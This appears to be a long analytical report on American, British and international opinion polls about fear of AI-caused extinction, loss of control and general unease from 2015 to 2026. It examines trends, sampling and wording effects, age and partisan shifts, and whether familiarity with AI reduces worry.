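If the fall appeared only when YouGov moved from short polls to long surveys, it might come entirely from the change of setting. The best evidence against this is from November 2023, when YouGov was still polling general samples of adults, apparently in the same short daily format as on 3 April. The "concerned" total had fallen by only three points, which is borderline, but the share who were not very or not at all concerned had risen from 40% to 47%, more than four standard errors. Most of that increase was in the "not at all" group, which grew from 17% to 23%. The "concerned" total fell by less than the unconcerned share rose because fewer people answered "not sure".

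The second April 2023 poll had 1,000 respondents, sampled citizens, and did not begin with the technology leaders' warning. If we use it instead of the very large poll, the fall to December 2024 is still ten points and still more than three standard errors.

Both comparisons are imperfect, because YouGov may have asked different questions before the extinction item in November than in April, and the second April poll had its own gloomy opening. Concern probably fell between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

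This uncertainty affects the recovery too. If the setting added four points to the April 2023 figure, a survey like the later ones would have found 42%. The fall to December 2024 would then shrink from ten points to six, but the change from April 2023 to April 2026 would go from a one-point fall to a three-point rise. So if the setting explains part of the fall, worry in 2026 may have been higher than in 2023.

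### Adults, citizens and voters

The samples also represent slightly different populations. On 3 April 2023 YouGov surveyed adults living in the United States, and in 2026 it surveyed adult citizens. This difference is too small to matter much. If one adult in twelve is not a citizen, and concern is twenty points higher among non-citizens, which would be a very large gap, leaving them out would lower the overall figure by less than two points.

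Changes in weighting could produce a composition effect, in which the total moves even though nobody has changed their mind. YouGov weighted its second April 2023 poll to be 33% Democratic and 28% Republican. By 2026 its targets were 31% and 33%. But the two parties had similar levels of concern about extinction in April 2026, at 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans, compared with 38% of independents. Applying the 2023 party shares to these figures changes the total by about a fifth of a percentage point.

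The share answering "not sure" is a more serious complication. It was 13% on 3 April 2023, 11% in November and 18% in April 2026. People may tire towards the end of a long survey and stop trying to decide, or more of them may be truly undecided. Among those who gave an opinion, the concerned share was about 53% in April 2023, 48% in November and 54% in April 2026. So the larger "not sure" group doesn't conceal a fall in worry. If anything, it makes worry in 2026 look slightly lower, relative to 2023, than it was among people with an opinion.

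### A steady total with different people in it

Total concern was nearly the same in April 2023 and April 2026, but the gap between age groups disappeared. In the second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov had also found older people less concerned in its sample of 20,810. By April 2026, the shares were 43% among adults under 30 and 44% among those aged 65 and over.

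The 2026 survey had 283 respondents under 30 and 209 aged 65 or over, so each percentage has a margin of error of seven to nine points. But the 17-point fall among the young and the 14-point rise among the old are both larger than chance would normally produce. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, it is also harder to attribute the whole change to the rest of the questionnaire. A frightening or calming questionnaire would presumably push most people in the same direction, though a long survey might affect 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds differently.

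The total combines age groups whose worry changed in different directions, so an explanation that fits only the total may not explain the change in any group. The idea that Americans got used to AI might fit young people, but it would also have to explain why older people became more worried over the same years.

### The reading from September 2026

In September 2026, YouGov reported that concern had risen 19 points among liberals since 2023, to 61%, and fallen one point among conservatives, to 44%. These figures allow only a rough estimate of the national change, because the total also depends on moderates and people who give themselves no label. If liberals are 30% of adults and conservatives 35%, the liberals' rise adds 5.7 points to the total and the conservatives' fall subtracts about 0.4. If nobody else changed, concern would be around five points higher than in 2023. To cancel that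 out, concern among the remaining 35% of adults would need to have fallen by about 15 points.

A large drop of that kind in the middle seems unlikely, so the national figure had probably passed its 2023 level by then. A separate YouGov poll from the same month also found division, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In April the two parties had been only four points apart on extinction, but the difference in wording rules out a direct comparison.

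What rose in this series is concern about extinction, which is only a rough measure of fear of losing control.

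## Checking the trend against other American surveys

YouGov recorded a fall in concern about extinction by AI between April 2023 and late 2024, and then a recovery. If Americans became less worried and then more worried again, other pollsters who repeated a question over those years should have picked up some of the change. YouGov may have had a problem with its questionnaires or its pool of volunteers, but another company is unlikely to have had the same problem at the same time.

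Few of the other survey series cover extinction or loss of control, and those that do have gaps in the years that matter most. The long, regular series measure general unease about AI.

### Questions about human existence and control

Monmouth University in New Jersey asked the question closest in wording to YouGov's, and first asked it eight years earlier. Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

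| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Respondents | 1,005 | 805 |

The share of respondents who were worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. Monmouth reports a margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023, which is wide for a sample of 805 because of the weighting. If weighting had the same effect in 2015, the standard error of the change is about 3.9 points, and the rise is 2.8 times that. Chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in 200.

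Monmouth polled from 26 to 30 January 2023, more than two months before YouGov first asked about extinction. Fear for humanity's existence had already risen by then, so YouGov's 46% in April was probably higher than normal. A fall after April 2023 could have been a partial return to an older, lower level. Monmouth's data can't show whether it was, because both of its polls were done before April 2023.

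Fear for human existence rose by eleven points, but answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good to society was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who thought they would hurt the quality of life went from 54% to 56%. This is a good reason not to treat trends in general unease about AI as a substitute for trends in fear of extinction.

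The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey covers slightly later years. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran it in 2021, 2023 and late 2024, mainly to learn how Americans regard machines that might have feelings. Its index of perceived threat, which combines answers to several statements about harm from robots and AI, rose between 2021 and 2023, in line with Monmouth's result.

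The trend in perceived threat after 2023 is less clear, and the researchers advise caution about the trends up to 2024. Support for a related measure, a ban on developing sentient AI, kept rising, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If the earlier samples were about as large as the latest one, the rise over the three years is well beyond chance, but the four-point rise between 2023 and 2024 is statistically borderline. This is only indirect evidence about fear, because people might support a ban to spare the machines from suffering. Still, the 2024 survey ran in November and December, when YouGov's figure was at its lowest, and its results show no sign that the public was losing interest in restraint.

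The same survey shows that poll results can differ depending on where respondents are recruited. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples that were asked the 2024 questions at the same time. One had 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other survey panels, balanced to match the census. The other had 1,510 members of Prolific, a paid-study service, chosen with its "representative sample" option. Perceived threat averaged 4.72 in the first sample and 4.47 in the second. After weighting, the gap was 0.30 points, more than four standard errors.

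A researcher who used the balanced panels in 2023 and switched to Prolific in 2024 could therefore have reported a fall in perceived threat caused entirely by the switch. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI, but adjusting for these differences would not have solved the problem, because Pauketat and colleagues found that the characteristics they measured did not account for the gap in perceived threat.

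In August 2025, 67% of 4,446 adults surveyed by the market research company Ipsos said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control (*Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). This statement covers considerably more than losing control of AI itself. A respondent who expects AI to change the job market in ways no government can manage could agree with it without picturing a machine that people can't switch off.

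It is also a single reading. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* describes an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, from May 2023, in which 61% of 4,415 adults said that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The later figure of 67% was for a different statement, about "consequences people cannot control". Although both polls were large and came from Ipsos, the six-point difference may not reflect any change over time.

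### Series on general unease

Pew Research Center has the most regular series, because it has asked every year since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. Its report *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) extends the series to a survey conducted on 22–28 June 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
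| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has stayed within two points of that new level. The drop from 52% to 50% is in the same direction as YouGov's fall, but it is too small to count as a change. Pew's 2025 margin of error was 1.6 points, so if the 2023 survey was about as precise, the standard error of the difference is a little over one point. Samples of that size would very probably have shown a fall of five points or more.

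In their joint survey on business and society, Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Both the fall and the later rise would exceed sampling error even if each sample had only 500 people. Trust that businesses will use AI responsibly also fell in 2026, from 31% to 27%, but it did not fully return to its earlier level, remaining higher than in 2023 and 2024. Semafor reported the turn against AI in late July 2026, well before the alarming news of that September.

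Monmouth's results suggest that the 40% Bentley-Gallup found in 2023 was ordinary and the 31% it found in 2025 was unusually low. About 41% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in January 2023, as did 42% in 2015, and Monmouth cites a 1987 survey in which 39% gave that answer. The Bentley-Gallup figures may therefore show a temporary dip rather than a panic in 2023 that subsided and then returned. This comparison is weak evidence because it joins different pollsters and because Monmouth asked a hypothetical question, about what would happen "if computer scientists really were able" to develop AI. But it does show how a series that begins in 2023 encourages people to treat that year as unusual.

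Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI rose. The share of adults who worried about it at least a fair amount in their daily lives was 28% in April 2023, about 32% that June, and 44% between February and April 2025, in a much larger survey of about 5,600 adults. Rethink Priorities also asked the question between July and September 2024, and most of the increase had already happened by then. A randomly chosen adult from the 2025 survey had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, but only a 51% chance of being more worried than one from 2024.

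The two later surveys fall in the period when YouGov found the least concern about extinction. Daily worry about AI was higher then than in 2023, while concern about extinction was lower. Agreement with a statement that AI poses significant danger hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, which fits YouGov's nearly flat figures for those months.

Part of the increase that Rethink Priorities found could be an artefact of changing survey panels. Its 2023 samples came from Prolific, and if the later ones came from elsewhere, a gap between panels like the one Pauketat and colleagues found would raise measured worry. A rough calculation from their results suggests that a change of panel alone might turn an even chance into about 55%, compared with the observed 59%. This is only a guide to the possible size of the effect, because the AIMS threat index doesn't measure daily worry. Some of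 the increase is probably real.

Ipsos reported an early decline in Americans' concern about AI. It had surveyed people in the United States and 23 other countries in late 2021 and July 2023, and concern rose by an average of 12 points between the two surveys. When Ipsos repeated the questions to Americans in late 2023, in its regular Consumer Tracker survey, they trusted companies that use AI more, were more inclined to see benefits than drawbacks, and were less likely to say AI made them nervous. Ipsos' *Some of Americans' concerns about AI are waning* suggests that people may have been getting used to AI tools.

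The timing fits YouGov's results, in which the share of unconcerned people had grown by November 2023. However, Ipsos was comparing two different surveys, and people can answer the same question differently in a long international questionnaire than in a short domestic one. None of the items Ipsos listed was about extinction or control. The easing may also have been small, since early in 2025 Ipsos' *Americans still have a complicated relationship with AI* reported that 63% said AI made them nervous.

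Another Ipsos question spans the whole period. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 73% of 4,531 adults were worried about the increased use of AI, compared with 68% in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. If the earlier poll was about as large, chance alone would not normally produce a five-point difference. Without results from between the two polls, we can't tell whether worry rose steadily or dipped first.

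Quinnipiac University began asking most of its AI questions only in April 2025, so they can't show whether worry fell after 2023, but they do show a rise since April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, but even among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose even more, from 56% to 70%.

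One Quinnipiac question does go back to 2023, but it covers only people's own jobs. The share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The early dip is small enough to be chance. The later rise is less likely to be chance, but concern stayed between 34% and 36% on YouGov's similar question about jobs.

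### The polls of September and October 2026

In September 2026, after a burst of warnings about AI, several pollsters published striking figures within a few weeks. Most of these figures had no earlier answers to the same question to compare with, so they show how worried people were in September but not whether worry had risen.

Quinnipiac's 73% is the best-known figure. It combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This question was not among those Quinnipiac repeated from 2025 to March 2026. The figure shouldn't be read as a rise, because a similar share of voters already thought such a threat was possible in 2023. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report of a YouGov survey of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed in August 2023 that AI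 could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Believing in a threat is not the same as being concerned about it, so the two polls don't prove that nothing changed.

In the same Quinnipiac survey, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Few surveys measure fear of AI itself, so the question would be worth repeating, although it made respondents choose between the two dangers.

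The Quinnipiac University Poll did repeat its question about daily life, and the results barely changed. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. If the warnings frightened people, that fear didn't lead them to expect more harm from AI in their own lives.

The news organisation *Politico* asked over 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance and 17% were "almost certain", while 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented this as a new mood but gave no earlier figure for comparison. The poll also measured how likely people thought disaster was, and a person can see a moderate chance of it without being terrified.

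Three months earlier, 27% of registered voters in the poll that Jain reported had called extinction because of AI likely. The later figure is more than twice as high, but the two polls asked different questions. Many people may see a "moderate" chance of something without calling it "likely", which is a far simpler explanation than belief in the danger more than doubling over the summer.

The gap between political camps may be more informative than the totals, because both camps answered the same question in each poll. In August 2023, Republicans were three points more likely than Democrats to see a threat to human existence. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. This reversal is consistent with the large rise in concern that YouGov found among liberals, though the different wording could also have changed the gap.

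CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Its wording is closer to loss of control than that of the other September polls, which mostly don't specify who or what would cause the harm. But a result from a single month can't show whether worry has risen or fallen.

Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that 39% of 1,277 adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's poll was about as precise, chance alone would produce a difference of at least three points about one time in six. Any rise was small, but Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward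 AI* gives 35% for what appears to be the same question in mid-2026, which makes a slow rise a little more believable.

In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. This poll also shows opinion at one point in time rather than a trend, and it measures views on the speed of development. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told them he worried most about people losing their jobs, including his own. People like him can want slower development without fearing that machines will escape human control.

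Three polls in 2026 produced the same figure, 73%, for different opinions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, and in the September one, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The agreement is a coincidence, but a reader who sees the number repeated in the news could easily take it for confirmation.

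The polls do agree that opinion of AI was more negative than positive at the time. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. The comparison is evidence against the claim that the negative answers come from one loaded question. But it doesn't show whether worry is rising or falling, since answers to all five questions could lean negative in either case.

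### Where worry fell, and whether the fall lasted

Six repeated questions have at least one reading in 2023 and one in 2025 or 2026. They don't share a single shape.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April) | 36% (December) | 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
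| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: workers concerned about their own job | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |
| Reuters: worried about increased use of AI | 68% | – | – | 73% |
| Rethink Priorities: at least a fair amount of daily worry | 28% (April) | – | 44% | – |

Apart from YouGov's, only the Bentley-Gallup series shows a fall clearly larger than chance would explain. That fall came between 2023 and 2025 and had almost completely reversed by 2026. Several Ipsos measures eased between July and late 2023, which may have been the start of the same decline, but there are no later results for those questions to show how long it lasted. Pew's series jumped and then levelled off. Rethink Priorities' series rose, but the rise had slowed by early 2025. None of the five questions with a 2026 reading ended clearly below its 2023 level.

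The other surveys offer some independent support for the claim that some kinds of worry fell temporarily after 2023. The support is weaker than it looks for worry about extinction, because no other pollster here repeated a question on human existence or loss of control through the years from 2023 to 2026. YouGov's dip on that subject therefore has no direct check. Bentley-Gallup's dip is nearly the same size, but Monmouth's results from 2015 and 2023 show that opinion on harm and good can stay the same while fear for human existence moves by eleven points.

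The pollsters could all be right even though their trends differ. Someone who tries a chatbot in 2024 and finds it helpful might move from "more harm than good" to "equal amounts", which lowers Gallup's figure. The same person can remain more concerned than excited, which leaves Pew's figure unchanged. They can also think about AI more often because it is now on their phone and in their office, which may raise Rethink Priorities' figure.

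Age complicates the comparison further. Among adults under 30, the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults were already more negative in 2025 than in 2023, while the national figure was nine points lower, so the fall must have come from older people. If adults under 30 are about a fifth of the total, the share among everyone else went from roughly 42% in 2023 to 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Older people had therefore reversed only about half of their fall by 2026, and the rise among young adults brought the national figure the rest of the way back.

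YouGov's question on extinction shows the reverse pattern. Between April 2023 and April 2026, concern fell among adults under 30 and rose among those aged 65 and over. Both national totals ended almost where they began, but different age groups drove the recovery in each. The age results therefore don't fit the idea that the public as a whole relaxed about AI and then became worried again, even though both totals do. Young people may have moved from fearing extinction to expecting more ordinary harm, since the share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year.

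A January 2023 Monmouth poll is a reason to be careful with that account too. It found the young less worried than the old about AI threatening human existence, with 46% of those aged 18 to 34 worried and 61% of those aged 55 and over. By April, YouGov was finding the opposite. Monmouth's 15-point gap is only about twice its standard error, and Monmouth interviewed people by phone while YouGov surveyed volunteers online. But unless the age pattern reversed within ten weeks, at least one of the two polls was wrong about it. If YouGov's was wrong, worry later fell less among the young than it appears, and perhaps also rose less among the old.

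## Checking the trend in Britain and other countries

Most of the American series measure fear of extinction or general unease about AI, which are not quite the same as fear of losing control of it. The British government asked about loss of control directly in August 2023, when it showed 4,225 adults a list of possible risks from AI and let them choose up to three as the greatest; 34% chose humans losing control over AI. If the government had asked similar samples the same question in 2022 and 2024, it could have distinguished a change of about three points in either direction from chance, and would easily have detected a fall as large as the one YouGov found in the United States.

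### A single reading of loss of control

The 34% comes from the third wave of a government tracker survey, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI*. Job losses were the most common choice, at 45%. Another 35% chose the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills, about the same as loss of control, and only 14% chose biased AI.

The centre, a government body, suggested that so many people recognised existential risks because the subject had been in the news in the preceding months. This is plausible because the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had appeared less than three months earlier. But a single measurement can't show that fewer people would have chosen loss of control before the publicity.

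Because respondents could choose only three risks, the 34% also leaves out people who are worried about losing control of AI but more worried about three other risks. It may also include people who aren't very worried about any of them.

The surveys before and after 2023 asked about AI in other ways:

| Fieldwork | Sample | How the survey covered AI's harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2022 | 4,320 | Expected effect on jobs, fairness, healthcare and daily life | No result reported |
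| August 2023 | 4,225 | Up to three greatest risks from a list | 34% |
| July–August 2024 | 4,947 | Expected effect on jobs, online news, healthcare and other areas | No result reported |
| November 2025–March 2026 | 30,698 | Perceived risks, with more than three choices allowed | Not among the six most common |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022) focused on how people expected AI to affect everyday life and where they wanted the government to manage it carefully. The 2024 wave, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), returned to rating AI's effect area by area. The phrase "loss of control" appears in the 2024 report, but in an analysis of social media posts.

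The last row of the table comes from a different survey, the first Public Engagement Survey (DSIT, 2026). DSIT wrote to randomly chosen addresses and let people answer online or on paper, whereas the tracker's main sample came from an online panel. About 21% of the adults at those addresses took part, which is high for a modern poll. This survey is probably better than the tracker, but it has no earlier results to compare with.

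The two surveys are hard to compare because respondents in 2023 could choose only three risks of AI, while those in 2025/26 could choose more. The shares for the six most common risks in the new survey add up to 389%, so the average respondent must have chosen nearly four from those six alone. This difference may help explain why the share choosing job losses was 45% in 2023 and 63% in 2025/26. A similar change in the tracker was followed by a large jump: in 2022, 28% named insecure storage as the single greatest risk of data use, and a year later, when people could name more than one, 57% did.

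The tracker's question about AI's overall effect on society has a similar break. Among people who had heard of AI, the share expecting a negative effect (scores of 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10) rose from 20% in 2022 to 25% in 2023. For the 2024 report, DSIT evidently counted fewer of the middle scores as neutral. The negative share rose to 33%, but the positive share also rose, from 14% to 43%, while the neutral share fell from 58% to about 20%. Britons are unlikely to have become so much more hopeful and more pessimistic within a year. The new survey then used a scale from 1 to 10, so its results aren't directly comparable with either earlier version.

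### What the tracker can still show

One useful question did stay the same. In all three waves from 2022 to 2024, people who had heard of AI typed in a single word for how they felt about it. Dividing the published counts by the number of valid answers gives these shares:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scary | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Worry or worried | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Robot | 7% | 4% | 3% |

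The combined share for "scary" and "worry" rose from 19% in 2023 to 23% in 2024. Even with a generous allowance for weighting, chance alone would seldom produce a rise that large. Part of the rise could come from how the researchers grouped similar words, but these figures show no sign that public worry fell. In the United States, YouGov's figure for concern about extinction fell from 43% to 36% between November 2023 and late 2024.

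The share of people giving a frightened word rose while the share mentioning robots fell, but these words don't show what people were scared of. DSIT suggests that the decline of "robot" may mean people are moving from sensational ideas of AI to more realistic ones. That may be right, but people can stop picturing a metal robot and still fear losing control, perhaps of software.

Expectations about jobs followed a slightly different pattern. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on job opportunities for people like them rose from 34% in 2022 to 43% in 2023, then fell to 40% in 2024, when DSIT described the item as covering respondents and their families. The fall is probably slightly larger than chance alone would produce, but it reversed only a third of the earlier rise.

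### Threats to human survival

YouGov has a longer British series on extinction, in which it asks people to choose up to three of the most likely causes from a list. It first asked the question in 2016, then twice in early 2022, and again in 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement.

| Date | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Robots or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% |
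| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 30% | – |
| February 2022 | 61% | 41% | – | 7% |
| 2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |

AI's share hardly changed for six years, then rose by ten points in about fifteen months (YouGov, 2023). The rise was certainly real. One of the surveys in YouGov (2022) had 1,747 respondents. If the samples before and after the rise were about that size, the rise was about nine times its standard error under simple random sampling, or about seven times if weighting widened the error as much as in YouGov's American poll of April 2026.

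It is less certain that Britons had become more afraid. The share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. Nuclear war and climate change also lost nine points between them while AI gained ten, so some people may have swapped one of those threats for AI.

The same surveys included a question about whether the government should have contingency plans for dangers from robots and AI, which people could answer without weighing AI against other threats. In 2016, 27% said it should. By early 2022 the figure was 44%, and YouGov had already noted that support for planning against AI had changed more than any other answer since 2016. It reached 64% in 2023. So only the ranking question showed little change over the six years to 2022. Support for planning isn't the same as fear, since 62% also wanted plans for meteorites, but the increase suggests that Britons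 were taking AI more seriously before the headlines of 2023.

Answers to the ranking question can change within weeks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that the share choosing nuclear war had risen 18 points since late January, while the shares choosing other causes stayed about the same. So a burst of publicity about AI could plausibly add ten points to the share choosing AI, and the effect might fade just as fast.

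Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events (4387)* lists a later wave that YouGov conducted with 2,225 adults on 20–21 January 2025. London CND's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, from a group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, reports that two-thirds chose nuclear war. The increase for nuclear war doesn't show whether concern about AI changed, because respondents could choose up to three threats and nuclear war had risen before without lowering the share for any other threat. Only AI's share in the 2025 results can show whether its 2023 jump lasted.

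Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) found that 9% of respondents named AI, but this figure can't fill the gap because they had no list to choose from.

YouGov did repeat one other question about survival during 2023, asking Britons what comes to mind first when the topic of AI comes up. Around the middle of the year, 17% said its apocalyptic potential. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported 18% in November, during the week of an international summit on AI safety in Britain. In both surveys, about half thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. The question measures what people think of first, and the surveys were only a few months apart, but the share naming apocalyptic potential had not begun to fall by November. The summit may have helped to keep it up.

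### British opinion in 2025 and 2026

Most of the alarming recent British figures come without earlier results for the same question, so they don't show whether worry has changed. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity. Unlike the ranking question, this one didn't require people to weigh AI against nuclear war. In April 2026, King's College London found that only 18% of women and 30% of men agreed that AI is positive for humanity. Many of the others neither agreed nor disagreed, and those who disagreed could have been thinking of anything from unemployment to extinction.

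The evidence that general unease has grown is stronger. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after a week of warnings about the technology. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* says that UK adults increasingly believe AI's risks outweigh its benefits. One in three adults thought AI could put their own job at risk, as did nearly half of those under 50.

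Much of this unease may be about work. The Office for National Statistics regularly asks adults in Great Britain which issues facing the country are important, and the share choosing employment rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% in June 2025 and 54% in June 2026 (ONS, 2026). AI is only one possible reason, because the labour market was also weakening. But Britons who fear redundancy are likely to view AI more negatively, whether or not they think people could lose control of it. However, an earlier Public First poll found that UK adults were most familiar with AI-led unemployment but most worried about fake images or videos made to hurt someone's reputation.

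None of these British results shows a lasting fall in fear of losing control of AI or of extinction, but they don't rule one out, since a question asked only once can't show a fall. The simplest way to check would be for the government to repeat its 2023 question, word for word, with a new sample from the same kind of online panel. That would show whether the 34% had changed since 2023, though it would miss any dip and recovery in between.

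### How far the American results travel

Outside Britain, too, some polls have been run only once, so they can't show a trend. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* found in 2024 that 52% thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits, while 45% thought the opposite. Lowy asked the question only that year, and it measures general unease. The Elders' *Existential threats*, published by a group of former world leaders, draws on an August 2024 poll about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, which surveyed 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. A second wave could show whether concern changes in the same way in countries with very different politics and incomes.

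Ipsos' 32-country survey of 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. These differences are in general feeling about AI, not in fear of losing control, and a country's level of nervousness doesn't show whether worry there is rising or falling. Worry could fall in a nervous country and rise in an excited one while the first remains the more nervous of the two.

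The rise in worry up to 2023 is the part of the American trend with the most support from surveys abroad. Monmouth found that Americans' fear for humanity's existence had grown between 2015 and January 2023, and AI climbed YouGov's British list between early 2022 and mid-2023. In the 24 countries Ipsos surveyed in both late 2021 and mid-2023, concern about AI rose by an average of 12 points. The questions differ a good deal, but the results all moved in the same direction.

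The American fall after 2023 has no such support. Britons' one-word answers became more fearful between 2023 and 2024, and their expectations about jobs improved only slightly. Neither question measures fear of extinction, so that fear could have dipped in Britain as it did in America without affecting these answers. The British series covers the years before 2023, YouGov's American series covers the years after, and the two ask different questions, so joining them cannot establish a worldwide rise, fall and recovery.

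The American recovery may be even harder to generalise because it was so uneven politically. By September 2026, YouGov found liberals far more worried than in 2023 and conservatives about as worried as before. If American liberals became more worried partly because of who governs the country or who runs its AI companies, there is little reason to expect the same of left-leaning voters in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Finding out whether worry has fallen in any of those countries requires surveys taken there.

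## Testing whether familiarity lowers the worry

Concern about extinction by AI fell ten points in YouGov's American polling series between April 2023 and late 2024. Many Americans first used a chatbot during those months, so perhaps they stopped worrying because they got used to AI. Castro, an analyst TechNewsWorld interviewed about a Pew survey from August 2023, said that concerns about a technology usually fade as people become familiar with it.

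There are good reasons to expect familiarity to lower the worry. Regular use makes AI seem ordinary and shows people its mistakes, and it is hard to dread a machine that you have seen get simple things wrong. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar prediction, based on older research in which direct experience of a technology made people view it more favourably and understanding it helped them appreciate its limits. Novelty may also be frightening in itself. People once feared that radio would replace conversation, and few do now.

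However, an AI system's blunders reassure people only while it keeps making them. Someone who laughed at a chatbot in 2023 may find its successor unsettling in 2026. Similarly, concern rose along with awareness in the Pew survey, and Castro attributed the rise in concern to changes in the technology. People also learn little from using today's AI about a future system that nobody can switch off, so a person can be entirely relaxed about ChatGPT and still fear what comes after it.

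### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published survey seems to show that fear of losing control of AI fell because people became more familiar with it or better educated. The closest is a Dutch panel survey from 2023. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. They expected alarm to build after ChatGPT launched.

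The researchers started with 2,216 people and questioned them repeatedly until the autumn. Those who had heard of ChatGPT rated its effect on society on two seven-point scales, one from no effect to a large effect and the other from making society worse to making it better.

Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to about 88% in September and October, without a similar rise in alarm. With each survey wave, people expected ChatGPT to have a smaller influence on society, by around a tenth of a standard deviation after allowing for their previous answers. They also came to expect a slightly more positive influence.

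These results fit the familiarity hypothesis, and a panel is better evidence than a series of new samples. But other things besides familiarity also changed in 2023. To isolate the effect of familiarity, the researchers would have had to compare people who started using ChatGPT with people who didn't. They asked whether people had only heard of ChatGPT, had tried it, or used it regularly, but combined all three groups as "aware" in the analysis.

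About half of the original respondents had also dropped out by the last wave, and only 750 remained after the researchers excluded people for careless answers and other reasons. Neither scale measured fear of losing control. People may have expected less influence from ChatGPT simply because it had disappointed them.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) points the other way. It compares Swiss answers to the same questionnaire before and after the boom. Acceptance fell in five of seven decision-making scenarios, and the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from just under a quarter to 30%. The Swiss must have become more familiar with AI in between, yet they became less willing to let it make decisions.

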